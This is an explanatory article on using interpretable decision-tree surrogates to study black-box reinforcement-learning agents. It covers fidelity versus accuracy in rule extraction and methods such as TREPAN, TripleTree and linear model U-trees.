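# Using an interpretable model to study a black-box agent rather than to replace it

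## What agents, policies and interpretable imitations are

An agent is a system that repeatedly observes a situation and chooses an action that affects what comes next. Examples include a program that drives a car and one that sets the temperature and stirring rate of a vat of bacteria. Engineers often produce agents by machine learning, and the result is commonly a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on thousands or millions of adjustable numbers. Such a system is a black-box agent because nobody can read those numbers as instructions. An agent that a company keeps secret is also a black-box agent, even if its code is simple.

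One response is to fit a second model that imitates the agent's choices and is small and simple enough for a person to follow. Such a model is called interpretable, or sometimes "white box", and is usually a short decision tree.

### A driving agent as a decision process

Suppose a program controls the speed of a car. At each moment it receives a description of the situation, called the state: the car's speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead and the distance to the next junction. The program then picks an action, such as braking hard or holding its speed. The car and the traffic around it move, and the program receives a new state and a reward, a number the designers use to signal how well things are going. They might give +1 for each step of progress and −50 for a collision.

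The standard mathematical description of this loop is the Markov decision process (MDP), which Sutton and Barto set out in their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. An MDP consists of the possible states, actions and rewards, and a function p(s′, r | s, a), which gives the probability of arriving in state s′ with reward r after the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that the state must include everything about the past that affects the future. A single camera image would not meet this requirement, because it does not show whether the car ahead is slowing down.

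Designers also have to decide what counts as an action. In driving, as the same chapter points out, the actions could be movements of the pedals and wheel, torques at the tyres, twitches of the driver's muscles, or choices of where to go. An imitation predicts only the kind of action the designers chose, so a decision tree fitted to pedal movements doesn't show why the car is heading north.

A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. In symbols, π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, though many policies simply assign one action to each state. What a learning agent tries to maximise is the return, the total reward it collects from time t onwards:

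Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the car is approaching an occupied junction. If it drives on, it earns 1 three times and then collides, for a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 − (0.729 × 50), or about −34. If it waits for three steps, earning nothing, and then drives safely for ever, its return is 0.729 × 10, or 7.29. Waiting is a much better policy, although it earns less at each of the first three steps. The reward at one step therefore doesn't show whether an action is right or wrong. Bewley (2020) notes in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?* that an MDP has no "correct" actions to check a policy against, so a policy can be judged only by its return.

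### A tree small enough to read

Here is an invented decision tree for the driving agent, with three splits:

```
Gap to the vehicle ahead under 10 m?
├─ yes → brake hard
└─ no  → Next junction within 20 m?
         ├─ no  → accelerate
         └─ yes → Another vehicle closer to that junction?
                  ├─ yes → brake gently
                  └─ no  → hold speed
```

A reader starts at the top question, the root, and follows the answers down to a leaf, which holds an action. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) explains that each route from root to leaf is an if-then rule, so this tree contains four rules. Its depth, the length of the longest route, is three, so no decision requires more than three questions.

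The tree can also be used to answer "what if" questions. Suppose the car is 30 metres behind the next vehicle and 15 metres from a junction, and another vehicle is closer to that junction. The tree's action is to brake gently, but it would be to hold speed if the other vehicle were further from the junction. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2020), in *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning*, cite such counterfactual explanation as one use of trees.

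A decision tree can still explain single decisions after it has grown too large to read as a whole. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes a strict test of transparency called "simulatability", which requires that a person be able to take the input and the model and work through every calculation in reasonable time. Lipton adds that a tree's total size can grow much faster than the route from root to leaf. For example, a tree with ten questions on every route has 1,024 leaves. A person can follow one decision in ten checks, but would have to hold 1,024 rules in mind to know the whole policy.

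Authors disagree about where the limit lies. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) puts it at a tree of depth two with four leaves "for a person of normal cognition", which is one level shallower than the driving tree above. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) uses the old estimate that working memory holds seven items, give or take two. In its test case, the video game Seaquest, an earlier rule-based policy called NUDGE needs 16 rules and an average of 23.56 condition checks per decision, while the paper's own system, NEXUS, needs two to four rules and about three checks. NEXUS needs fewer because neural networks handle the low-level control, so a good part of its behaviour remains unreadable.

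Most such limits are rules of thumb, but a survey of readers offers some evidence. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) asked 69 people 98 questions about trees and recorded how long they took and whether they were right. The most important factor was how deep in the tree they had to go to find the answer. This fits with *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa et al., 2026), which limits the depth of its trees to reduce the mental effort of tracing a path. However, the trees in the survey's main tasks had at most 11 leaves, so the result may not hold for trees with hundreds.

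Size is also only part of what makes a model readable. Any driver understands "gap to the vehicle ahead", but not "output 47 of the image filter". Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, measure readability by the number of leaves but concede that people may find a larger tree with clear attributes easier than a smaller one without them. Lipton suggests that a deep tree may even be less transparent than a compact neural network. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025), trees did better than networks on the time needed to compute an action, but networks could do better on the size of the written-out policy.

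### Fitting the tree to the agent

Distillation means fitting a simpler model to the outputs of a more complex one. Bewley, Lawry and Richards did this for simulated cars, in steps that are typical of the method:

1. They let 11 vehicles drive on five track layouts and recorded each vehicle's states and actions. After evening out the number of examples per action, they had 125,000.
2. They described each state in terms a person could understand. Eight basic operations, such as finding the next vehicle ahead or subtracting one speed from another, produced 308 candidate features.
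3. They grew a tree with CART, a standard algorithm that picks, at each node, the question that best separates the recorded actions from one another.
4. They pruned the full-grown tree back in stages, which gave them a series of ever smaller trees, and chose among these.

In the third step, the algorithm needs a measure of how mixed the actions at a node are. A common one is the Gini impurity, 1 − Σpₖ², where pₖ is the share of examples with action k. A node with 80 examples of braking and 20 of accelerating scores 1 − (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.32, and a node with only braking scores 0. Bewley and colleagues adapted the measure so that it penalizes confusing gentle with hard braking less than confusing hard braking with acceleration. The algorithm doesn't use reward. It fits the tree to predict the agent's actions, whether or not they are good.

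The researchers tested the approach on two driving policies that they had written by hand, so they knew what the trees should recover. One policy was itself a tree with 39 leaves. The other included a feedback controller that no finite tree can reproduce exactly. Even the most heavily pruned trees predicted the action correctly in more than 90% of unseen cases on average, and accuracy for the second policy levelled off at about 97.5%. Trees transferred poorly to other tracks if they were fitted only on the smallest track or if their features left out the junctions.

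Ringer and Tokic applied the same idea to trained neural networks, using trees with up to 1,024 leaves. On the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the tree grew far larger than necessary, and pruning cut it to six leaves with no loss of performance. But on a simulated two-legged walker, the unpruned tree collected an average reward of 1,815 per run, compared with 3,917 for the network.

Recordings contain only the states that the agent visits. If the tree took over the car and braked a little late, it could reach a state that the agent never gets into, err again there, and drift further away. When two policies reach different states because their actions differ, this is called covariate shift. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the worst case: an imitator that errs with probability ε in the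 states its teacher visits can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, that is 10 mistakes, compared with the 0.1 expected if the error rate stayed the same throughout.

### Surrogates, global and local

A surrogate is an interpretable model that people use to study the agent it imitates. A global surrogate imitates the agent's whole policy. The driving tree is one, because it assigns an action to every state the car can meet. A local surrogate imitates the policy only in states close to that of one decision. For example, to find out why the car braked sharply outside a school, an engineer could vary that state a little (slightly faster, slightly further from the crossing), get the agent's action for each variant, and fit a small tree to those actions alone. The local tree can be simpler because it has less to imitate, but the engineer can't use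 it to predict what the car will do on a motorway. Fitting it also requires an agent that the engineer can query at will, whereas recordings are enough to fit a global tree.

Writers on interpretability also distinguish models that are interpretable by design from explanations added afterwards. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) describes the first as models whose structure allows direct understanding, and the second, "post-hoc" methods, as approximate explanations of models without such a structure. Lipton observes that people give explanations of the second kind when they offer reasons for their decisions, since nobody can inspect the workings of their brains.

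The same decision tree can be an interpretable policy or a post-hoc explanation, depending on whether it drives the car. If it does, the route through its questions is how the car came to brake. If the neural network drives, that route is a reconstruction that may be wrong. The field's vocabulary does little to distinguish the two roles. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on how to evaluate explanations, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) complain that authors use "interpretability", "transparency", "explainability" and similar words inconsistently.

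### Rule extraction and its four criteria

Researchers were making readable imitations of neural networks long before they turned to agents. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, traces the practice to Gallant, who in 1988 published a routine for extracting if-then rules from a simple network to explain an expert system's conclusions. Rule extraction became a field of its own during the 1990s. "Decompositional" methods derived rules from the individual units inside a network and then combined them. "Pedagogical" methods treated the network as opaque and looked for rules that led directly from its inputs to its outputs. Fitting a tree to a driving agent's recorded actions is pedagogical, so it requires no access to the agent's code.

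Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* introduced TREPAN, a close ancestor of today's methods, in the mid-1990s. The algorithm extracts a decision tree from a trained network. Ordinary tree-growing runs short of data near the bottom of the tree, because every split divides the remaining examples. TREPAN avoids this by generating new inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the path to a split and labelling them with the network's answers, so that every split is based on at least 1,000 examples. Craven and Shavlik limited the trees to 15 internal nodes to keep them readable. On heart-disease records, the extracted tree agreed with the network in 94.1% of test cases and gave the correct diagnosis in 81.8%, compared with 84.5% for the network and 71.0% for a tree grown from the records alone by a standard method.

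*Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) proposed four criteria for judging extracted rules, including agreement with the network and correctness. Nine years later, Zhou called this the prevailing framework and gave the usual way of measuring each criterion.

| Criterion | Usual measure for a network | Counterpart for the driving agent |
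|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Share of test examples on which the rules agree with the network | Share of states in which the tree and the agent choose the same action |
| Accuracy | Share of test examples that the rules classify correctly | No exact counterpart; Bewley substitutes the return the tree would earn if it drove the car |
| Consistency | Whether rules from different training sessions classify the test examples alike | Whether trees fitted to Monday's and Tuesday's recordings choose the same actions |
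| Comprehensibility | Number of rules, and number of conditions in each | Four rules with one to three conditions each |

For an agent, measured fidelity also depends on which states the test includes. The criteria can conflict, since a tree that copies the agent faithfully also copies its mistakes. The engineer now has a network that drives the car and a tree that mostly agrees with it, and could install either one. Which criterion should give way depends on what the tree is for, and no fitting algorithm can decide that.

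## The case for separating explanation from replacement

Zhou's position grew out of an experiment by Zhou, Jiang and Chen (2003), who wrote a program that extracts rules from an ensemble, a group of neural networks that vote on each answer. With one configuration, the rules matched the ensemble closely but were only moderately accurate. With another, they matched it less well but predicted better than the ensemble did. Users had to choose between fidelity to the ensemble and accuracy, and the prevailing criteria didn't help them choose because they included both.

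A year later, Zhou concluded that the criteria were at fault. People extract rules either to get an accurate model they can read or to understand a network, and each purpose makes one of the two criteria irrelevant. Bewley agrees and argues that the need to choose is even greater when the black box is an agent.

### A case the network gets wrong

Zhou's definitions compare three functions on a set of test examples. For an example x, h(x) is the correct answer, f_N(x) is the network's answer and f_R(x) is the answer from the extracted rules. Then:

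fidelity = 1 − Prob[f_R(x) ≠ f_N(x)]

accuracy = 1 − Prob[f_R(x) ≠ h(x)]

Fidelity is much easier to measure than accuracy. An engineer can make up any number of inputs and record the network's outputs, but measuring accuracy requires examples for which somebody already knows the right answer.

Suppose a network that reads heart patients' records classifies a sick patient as healthy. If the rules extracted from it also output "healthy", they gain fidelity but lose accuracy, and the reverse is true if they output "sick". Zhou calls this the fidelity–accuracy dilemma and notes that an extraction algorithm may run into it without anyone noticing, because the algorithm can implicitly detect the network's mistake while searching for rules.

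The dilemma arises only where the network is wrong, because on every other example the faithful answer is also the correct one. It can therefore arise on only 1% of examples if the network is 99% accurate, and on none if the network is perfect. Bewley accepts this but remarks that people would have much less reason to explain a black box they knew to be perfect.

### How fidelity limits the gap in accuracy

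It is possible to work out how far the two measures can pull apart. Where the rules and the network give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so the example adds nothing to the difference between their accuracies. Where they give different answers, one may be right and the other wrong, and the example then counts once towards the difference. The difference in accuracy therefore can't exceed the share of examples on which they disagree:

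|accuracy of model − accuracy of black box| ≤ 1 − fidelity

Suppose a network is 90% accurate and a rule set is 95% accurate, so that on 1,000 examples the network makes 100 errors and the rules make 50. Fidelity, the share of examples on which the two agree, is then at most 95%, whatever algorithm produced the rules. It reaches 95% if the rules' 50 errors all repeat the network's, because the two then disagree only on the 50 errors that the rules correct. It falls to 85% if the rules correct all 100 of the network's errors and make 50 new ones.

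At 100% fidelity, the limit of the bound, the rules must be exactly as accurate as the network. *NN2Rules* (2022) describes a method that achieves this by converting a network completely into a list of rules. The full list always gives the network's answer, so it has the same accuracy on test data. A shorter list is easier to understand but slightly less accurate than the network.

The bound is only a limit, and real trees often stay well inside it. The results that Craven and Shavlik reported for their TREPAN algorithm in the 1990s show how far:

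| Task | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Difference | Disagreement (1 − fidelity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 2.7 points | 5.9% |
| Promoters (DNA sites where the copying of a gene starts) | 90.6% | 87.6% | 3.0 points | 14.3% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 2.7 points | 7.6% |
| Congressional voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 1.4 points | 4.1% |

The promoter task is the most instructive. The network was 90.6% accurate and the tree 87.6%, and they disagreed on 14.3% of the sequences. A sequence either is a promoter or isn't, so exactly one of them was right in each disagreement. The tree must therefore have made new errors on about 8.7% of the sequences and corrected the network on about 5.7%. Since the network was wrong on only 9.4%, the tree gave the right answer for about 60% of the network's mistakes. A biologist who studied the tree to find out where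 the network fails would have missed most of the failures, and could not have discovered this by comparing the two accuracies.

### Rule extraction "using" and "for" neural networks

Zhou proposes treating the two purposes as separate tasks with separate criteria. Rule extraction *using* neural networks aims for an accurate, readable model, and the network is just a tool for producing it. Zhou argues that networks are worth using only because they predict better than other methods on some problems, and that people should use a different method if it predicted better. Rules that predict well are therefore enough, whether or not they resemble the network. For this task, Zhou drops fidelity from the criteria and keeps accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility (ACC). By these criteria, the more accurate rules in the 2003 experiment are the better choice.

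Rule extraction *for* neural networks is meant to explain how a trained network works, so the rules should reproduce its behaviour as closely as possible, including its mistakes. For this purpose, Zhou drops accuracy as a criterion and keeps fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility (FCC). Rules more accurate than the network are even undesirable, because they don't show how the network behaves.

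Zhou calls understanding the network a "secondary goal" and replacing it the principal one. That ranking makes sense for a researcher who can choose which model to use, but less so for a regulator who must examine a lender's scoring system and cannot replace it. Bewley makes the same distinction without ranking the two goals, and describes both kinds of work as worth pursuing.

On the "using" side, however, pursuing fidelity can also improve accuracy. In all four of Craven and Shavlik's tasks, the trees extracted from networks were more accurate than trees grown directly from the data, although the difference on the promoter task was not statistically significant. On protein-coding DNA, the extracted tree reached 91.4% with 10 internal nodes, while a standard algorithm reached 90.3% with 155. Each of the extracted tree's questions could combine several conditions, so it was not quite as simple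 as the count suggests. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, attributes such gains to the trees' faithfulness to the networks. When a tree is less accurate than its network, making it more faithful will often make it more accurate too. This doesn't contradict Zhou, whose claim is about how to judge the finished rules, but a builder who ignores fidelity from the start may give up a useful training signal.

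*A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) still uses this distinction, citing Zhou for the view that rule extraction serves two tasks, one judged by fidelity and the other by accuracy on new data. It places earlier work on extracting rules from tree ensembles (large collections of decision trees) under the second task.

### Agents without correct answers

Zhou wrote about classification, where every example x has a right answer, h(x). An agent has no equivalent of h(x), so Bewley replaces accuracy with the expected return, averaged over the states the interpretable model visits. The criteria for a replacement are then return, consistency and comprehensibility.

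A model can match an agent's return without behaving like the agent, which makes the conflict worse. Suppose two programs drive around an empty ring road, one clockwise and the other anticlockwise, and each receives a reward of +1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, both have a return of 10. But they turn in opposite directions at the entrance, so anyone who used one to predict the other would be wrong from the first junction onwards. Bewley argues more generally that many very different policies can perform equally well, and that covariate shift makes their behaviour diverge further.

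High fidelity also doesn't guarantee a similar return. In classification, each disagreement loses at most one correct answer, which is why the bound holds, but a single disagreement with an agent can lose almost all of the return. In the earlier junction example, waiting had a return of 7.29 and driving on had a return of about −34. A tree that copied a cautious agent everywhere except at occupied junctions could agree with it 99% of the time and still crash.

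Craven's thesis shows how the right verdict on a model depends on its purpose. Craven fitted a tree to a network that forecast the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. He was disappointed that the tree agreed with the network about the direction of the next day's change only about 80% of the time, and adding more nodes barely helped. But when he simulated trading on the forecasts over 216 days, the tree's profits closely followed the network's. He explained that many of the network's forecasts were close to zero, where a tiny difference can reverse the predicted direction but little money is at stake. A trader who wanted a readable replacement could be happy with this tree. It would be less useful to an auditor asking why the network forecast a fall on a particular day, because the tree predicted the opposite direction about one time in five.

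Craven also fitted a tree to an agent, a neural network that controlled lifts in a simulated ten-storey building. The network had learned from rewards based on passengers' waiting times, and Craven noted that such a learner has no target output for each input. He instead measured how often the tree and the network chose the same action and how large the tree was. They agreed in about 90% of states, including under traffic patterns that the tree had not been fitted to, and the tree had four internal nodes. Agreement and size are two of the criteria that Zhou recommended eight years later for understanding a network.

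*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) reports a more recent case, in which the same method worked best with different settings for representing an agent and for replacing it. The agent adjusts antennas in a mobile phone network. Rules that sorted each measurement into six levels matched the agent's choices up to 80% of the time and collected a reward of about 10. Rules with only two levels matched it 70% of the time but collected 10.88, closer to the agent's own 11.08. The paper recommends six levels for representing the agent and two for replacing it. Zhou faced the same choice in 2003, with accuracy in place of reward.

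### The surrogate as a scientific instrument

Bewley says that a surrogate should be seen more as a "scientific instrument" than as a policy, and used to examine the agent and find its flaws, biases and instabilities. The agent stays in use alongside the surrogate. On this view, testing how well the surrogate performs in control makes no sense, just as nobody would try to win a football match by fielding sports analytics software.

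The comparison is not exact, because analytics software can't play football, while a decision tree that outputs "brake" or "accelerate" can drive a car. Researchers choose to use the tree for explanation instead, and this choice affects what it needs to output. Suppose that in the states that reach one leaf of the tree, the agent brakes 55% of the time and holds its speed 45% of the time. A tree driving the car would have to choose one action, but a surrogate can report the split, and Bewley wants such uncertainty to be made explicit. A surrogate could also predict the agent's expected return from a state, or the next state, instead of an action. Bewley later developed trees of this kind in the 2024 doctoral thesis *Tree Models for Interpretable Agents*.

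The instrument view also explains Bewley's most surprising claim, that it is "an actively bad result" if the surrogate performs better than the black box. Suppose a driving agent often fails to brake for cyclists at dusk. An engineer fits a small tree to the agent's recorded actions, and the tree doesn't test light levels. Because the agent brakes for cyclists in most of the recordings, the tree brakes for them at all hours. The tree is a safer driver than the agent, but an engineer who reads it will conclude that the agent brakes for cyclists and will send the agent out at dusk. The tree omits the fault that the engineer needed to find, much as the promoter tree corrected most of its network's errors.

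One could object that the engineer has also learned that a few readable rules drive better than the agent. That would be a good reason to retire the agent, and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues generally for using interpretable models in high-stakes decisions. Bewley could accept this. The engineer has found a possible replacement for the agent, and should now judge the tree by its return and stop treating it as a description of the agent. It would be wrong to keep the agent on the road and cite the tree's good driving as evidence that the agent is safe.

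### A faithful surrogate that predicts poorly

A surrogate can also perform much worse than the black box it imitates, even when its measured fidelity is high. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, tested this on records of medical insurance costs, with three models:

- a neural network trained to predict the costs;
- a plain linear model, a weighted sum of the inputs, fitted to the same costs;
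- a linear surrogate, also a weighted sum, but fitted to the network's predictions.

R² is the share of the variation that a model accounts for, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. The surrogate fitted the network's predictions with an R² of 0.92. On the real costs, however, it scored only 0.67, below both the network (0.87) and the plain linear model (0.78), which has the same form as the surrogate but was fitted without the network.

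Ordinary linear fitting finds the weighted sum with the highest possible R² on the records it is given, so no linear copy of a network can beat it on those records. This makes the order of the two linear models less surprising, but the size of the gap is harder to explain. If both models had been fitted and scored on the same records, a gap of 0.11 would mean that a simple linear correction could raise the network's score from 0.87 to 0.98. Such a large gain from a simple correction is unlikely, so some of the surrogate's poor score probably comes from the choice of test records or the details of the fitting. The general pattern therefore deserves more weight than the exact figures.

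For someone who wants a readable replacement for the network, the result counts against choosing a model by its fidelity, which Zhou had already advised against in 2004. That person should use the plain linear model. For someone who wants to know what the network will predict, the relevant figure is the surrogate's 0.92 fidelity to the network, not its 0.67 on real costs. Eshbaugh is challenging the assumption that a surrogate which matches a network must also capture what makes the network predict well. The experiment is good evidence against that assumption, but it is not evidence against using fidelity to judge a description of the network.

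Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reached a similar view about a different technique, one that divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. Researchers had disagreed about which of two versions of the technique was correct. Chen and colleagues argued that the choice depends on whether the explanation should be true to the model or true to the data. One version did better in their credit risk example and the other in their biological discovery example. A rejected loan applicant needs to know how the lender's model works, even if the model is wrong about the world, whereas a biologist uses the model only to learn about genes.

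In Eshbaugh's study, the surrogate can't explain why the network predicts better than the plain linear model, which is a reasonable question to ask about a black box. The network did better because it had learned patterns that no weighted sum can express, and those patterns lie in the part of its behaviour that the surrogate missed. A fidelity of 0.92 was too low for this question. Answering it would take a more faithful surrogate, or one that can express curves and thresholds.

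Another experiment by Eshbaugh, on California house prices, comes closer to Bewley's worry about surrogates that outperform the models they explain. Eshbaugh trained a network on districts in the middle 80% of incomes and tested it on the richest 10%, where its typical error rose from 0.519 to 0.927. The linear surrogate was clearly worse than the network in the middle range but better in the rich districts. Its fidelity was about 0.65 in both, so an analyst who monitored only fidelity would have missed the rise in the network's error. That fidelity is low for an instrument, since it leaves about a third of the variation in the network's predictions unexplained. But even a perfectly faithful surrogate would only have reproduced the network's bad predictions, and the analyst would have needed real house prices to recognise them as bad.

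## Models built only to study an agent

A surrogate that serves only as a "scientific instrument" can do much more than predict the agent's next action.

### One tree for actions, value and movement

*TRIPLETREE* (Bewley and Lawry, 2021) describes a decision tree that predicts an agent's action, the return it will collect and how its state will change. An observer records the state, action and reward at every time step, in order, and needs no access to the agent's code. The features of the state must be ones a person already understands, such as position or speed.

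The observer uses this recording to calculate two more quantities for each step. The value is the return the agent collected from that step onwards. The state change is the next state minus the current one, so a car that speeds up from 10 to 12 metres per second has a change in speed of +2.

CART would score each candidate question on actions alone, but TripleTree scores it on all three quantities:

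score = θ_A × (Q_A / I_A) + θ_V × (Q_V / I_V) + θ_D × (Q_D / I_D)

Q_A is how much the question reduces the mixture of actions at a node. Q_V and Q_D are how much it reduces the variance of the value and of the state change. Dividing each by I, the mixture or variance in the whole recording, puts them on the same scale. The user chooses the weights θ. Weights of 1, 0 and 0 give an ordinary tree of the agent's policy. Weights of 0, 1 and 0 give a tree that models only value, and weights of 0, 0 and 1 give one that models only the state change.

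Here is an invented example with two candidate questions for the driving agent:

| Question | Action | Value | State change | Score with equal weights | Score with weights 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap to the vehicle ahead under 10 m? | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Next junction within 20 m? | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

With equal weights, the tree splits on the gap, which mostly separates braking from accelerating. Giving value more weight produces a different tree for the same agent, one that splits on the junction and mostly separates safe situations from low-value ones.

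The algorithm keeps splitting the leaf with the most remaining variation, taking into account how many examples it holds, until the tree reaches a size limit. Each finished leaf stores a predicted action, an average value and an average state change. It also stores how often the agent moves from that leaf to each of the others, and how long this takes.

### Maps and rules from a simulated road

Bewley and Lawry first tested TripleTree on a vehicle that moves along a straight road with a wall at each end. The vehicle's state is its position and speed, and its only choice is whether to accelerate slightly to the left or to the right. They made four versions of this task with different rewards for speed and for hitting each wall, and computed an optimal policy for each to serve as the agent. They then recorded 10,000 steps per agent and grew trees with up to 200 leaves.

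Trees with equal weights eventually predicted actions and state changes almost as well as trees devoted to one of these alone, but they did noticeably worse on value. In an appendix to the preprint, Bewley and Lawry (2020) compared 21 sets of weights and chose 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 as a good compromise. Compromise is probably easier on this road than it usually is, because the agent's action is an acceleration and so nearly determines the change in speed.

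The road has only two features, position and speed, so each leaf is a rectangle on a chart of one against the other. Colouring the rectangles by action, value or number of visits gives a map of the agent, and arrows for the average state change show where the vehicle is heading. In the version where hitting either wall costs 100 points, the action map has a Z-shaped boundary that keeps the vehicle swinging back and forth around the middle. The value map shows how far the vehicle can stray before a crash becomes likely. In another version, the action map has an isolated patch where the vehicle accelerates towards the right-hand wall. A crash is unavoidable there, and the agent collects reward for speed before it happens.

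The same rectangles also yield explanations in words. For one state on the road, the tree gives three:

- **Factual:** the action is +0.001 because the position is between 1.1 and 1.32 and the speed is between 0.021 and 0.045.
- **Counterfactual:** the action would be −0.001 if the speed were at least 0.045.
- **Temporal:** the action changed from +0.001 to −0.001 because the position reached 1.48.

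To find a counterfactual, the program finds the nearest point in every leaf with the alternative action. It chooses the point that changes the fewest features and breaks ties by choosing the closest. This keeps the explanation short, but the program always prefers one large change to two small ones, so it may choose a state that the agent rarely visits and for which the tree has little data. The temporal method works only for states with two features.

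All three sentences are true of the tree by construction, but they are true of the agent only if the tree's boundary is in the right place. An engineer could test this by giving the agent states on either side of the boundary.

### A lopsided lander

The harder test was LunarLander, a simulation in which a craft with two engines must land between two flags. Its state has eight numbers, including position, velocity and tilt. Bewley and Lawry studied a neural network that had the highest score in a public collection of trained agents. They recorded 100,000 steps and used held-out data to choose a tree with 450 leaves. They drew two-dimensional maps of the state space by either averaging over the other six dimensions or holding them fixed.

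The agent behaved asymmetrically even though the task is symmetric. The maps showed a higher value for landings from the left. The researchers also used the tree to simulate routes, by finding the most probable sequence of leaves between two places and fitting a path to the arrows along it. Routes from the right were wider and sometimes missed the landing zone, after which the craft had to shuffle along the ground. The craft also recovered smoothly from a tilt in one direction but overshot when recovering from a tilt in the other. A high average score would not have revealed these differences.

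However, the maps and the simulated routes came from the same tree, so they can't confirm each other. The tree's prediction errors on the lander also stayed well above zero. And a simulated route can join moves that never follow one another in the agent's real behaviour. If every craft entering a region from the left goes on to land, and every craft entering from above drifts away, the tree still allows a route that enters from the left and drifts away. Bewley and Lawry could have checked the asymmetry directly by starting the real agent from mirrored positions, but they don't report doing so.

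They concede that studying a black box only through its behaviour is "inherently limited", and cite Noam Chomsky's 1959 criticism of the behaviourist psychologist B. F. Skinner. But they argue that such study can still help to find failures, and that it may be the only option when nobody understands the mechanism or the owner withholds access. TripleTree can show where the agent does badly, what it tends to do next and which small change would alter its action, but not what the network computes to choose that action.

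### Modelling the agent's own estimates

Many networks estimate how well each action will turn out. TripleTree's value figures don't show these estimates, because those figures come from the rewards the agent actually received. The quantity being estimated is Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. A deep Q-network is a neural network that estimates Q for every action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

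Liu, Schulte and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees*, fitted trees to these estimates, with a separate tree for each action. Every leaf holds a small formula, a weighted sum of the state's features:

Q ≈ w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

If each leaf held a single number, the tree would need many leaves to represent an estimate that rises steadily with speed, but one leaf with a linear model may be enough. The tree can grow while the trained network plays. The algorithm collects a batch of states, actions and Q estimates and adjusts the weights in each leaf. When adjusting the weights no longer improves a leaf's fit enough, the algorithm splits that leaf using the question that most reduces the variation in Q.

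In one of their tests, Mountain Car, a weak car has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of the right-hand one. The tree's highest estimate is for pushing right when the car is moving left but has almost stopped, and for pushing left when it is climbing the left-hand hill at a higher speed. Pushing left there gains height for the final run. For Cart Pole, a pole-balancing task, the researchers calculated how much each feature contributes to the tree. The pole's angle had the most influence, almost four times that of the cart's speed.

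Liu and colleagues note that these rankings match the common understanding of the tasks. This is weak support, because a tree could match common sense even if the network relied on something odd. The method also requires the network's numerical estimates, so an outsider with only recordings of the agent's actions couldn't use it.

The most useful result is a comparison with M5, an older algorithm that also puts formulas in the leaves. Both models learned from records of the network's training. The error is the average difference between a model's estimates of Q and the network's, and the reward is what each model collected per game when it chose the actions.

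| Task | M5 error | U-tree error | M5 reward | U-tree reward | Network reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 0.183 | 0.467 | −178.7 | −154.6 | −126.4 |
| Cart Pole | 19.1 | 13.8 | 50.0 | 145.8 | 175.5 |
| Flappy Bird | 0.016 | 0.019 | 78.3 | 97.6 | 123.4 |

In Mountain Car and the video game Flappy Bird, M5 matched the network's estimates more closely than the U-tree did but played worse. Liu and colleagues explain that the records include many poor choices from early in training. M5 fits all the records equally, while the U-tree fits recent play more closely. Small errors can also change how a model plays, because an agent's choice depends only on which estimate is highest. If the network's estimates are 20.0 for left and 20.5 for right, errors of 0.3 in opposite directions can reverse the choice, while adding 5 to both doesn't change it.

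### When a U-tree can stand in for the network

In *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning*, Green and Sheppard later asked when a U-tree's explanations can serve as a proxy for the network's. They reasoned that the tree and the network must at least behave alike. For each of three control tasks, they trained two networks that scored similarly but differed in robustness, measured by how much random noise in its Q estimates a network could tolerate before its score dropped.

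On Cart Pole, both networks achieved the maximum score of 500. Trees fitted to the more robust network scored between 54 and 75. Trees fitted to the less robust one scored between 15 and 19, slightly below the 21 that random actions achieved. Yet after pruning, the less robust network's trees were closer to its Q estimates, with a median error of about 1.2, compared with about 1.4 for the more robust network's trees. On Mountain Car, trees fitted to the more robust network again scored higher, and those fitted to the less robust one did no better than random actions. Results were mixed on the third task, swinging a jointed chain up to a target height.

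Green and Sheppard suggest that a tree in control reaches states for which the less robust network never learned a good policy. They propose using the tree to find these states and then training the network further on them, so the surrogate would help improve the network as well as diagnose its weaknesses.

It is disputable whether poor play disqualifies a surrogate, since Bewley considers a surrogate's performance in control irrelevant. A tree that chose different actions from the network in the states the network visits would be seriously defective, because it would be an explanation of choices the network never made. But a low score could also result from covariate shift once the tree is in control. Comparing the two models' actions in the states the network visits would distinguish these cases, but Green and Sheppard compared Q estimates and scores instead. They also had only two networks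 per task, and the two may have differed in more than robustness.

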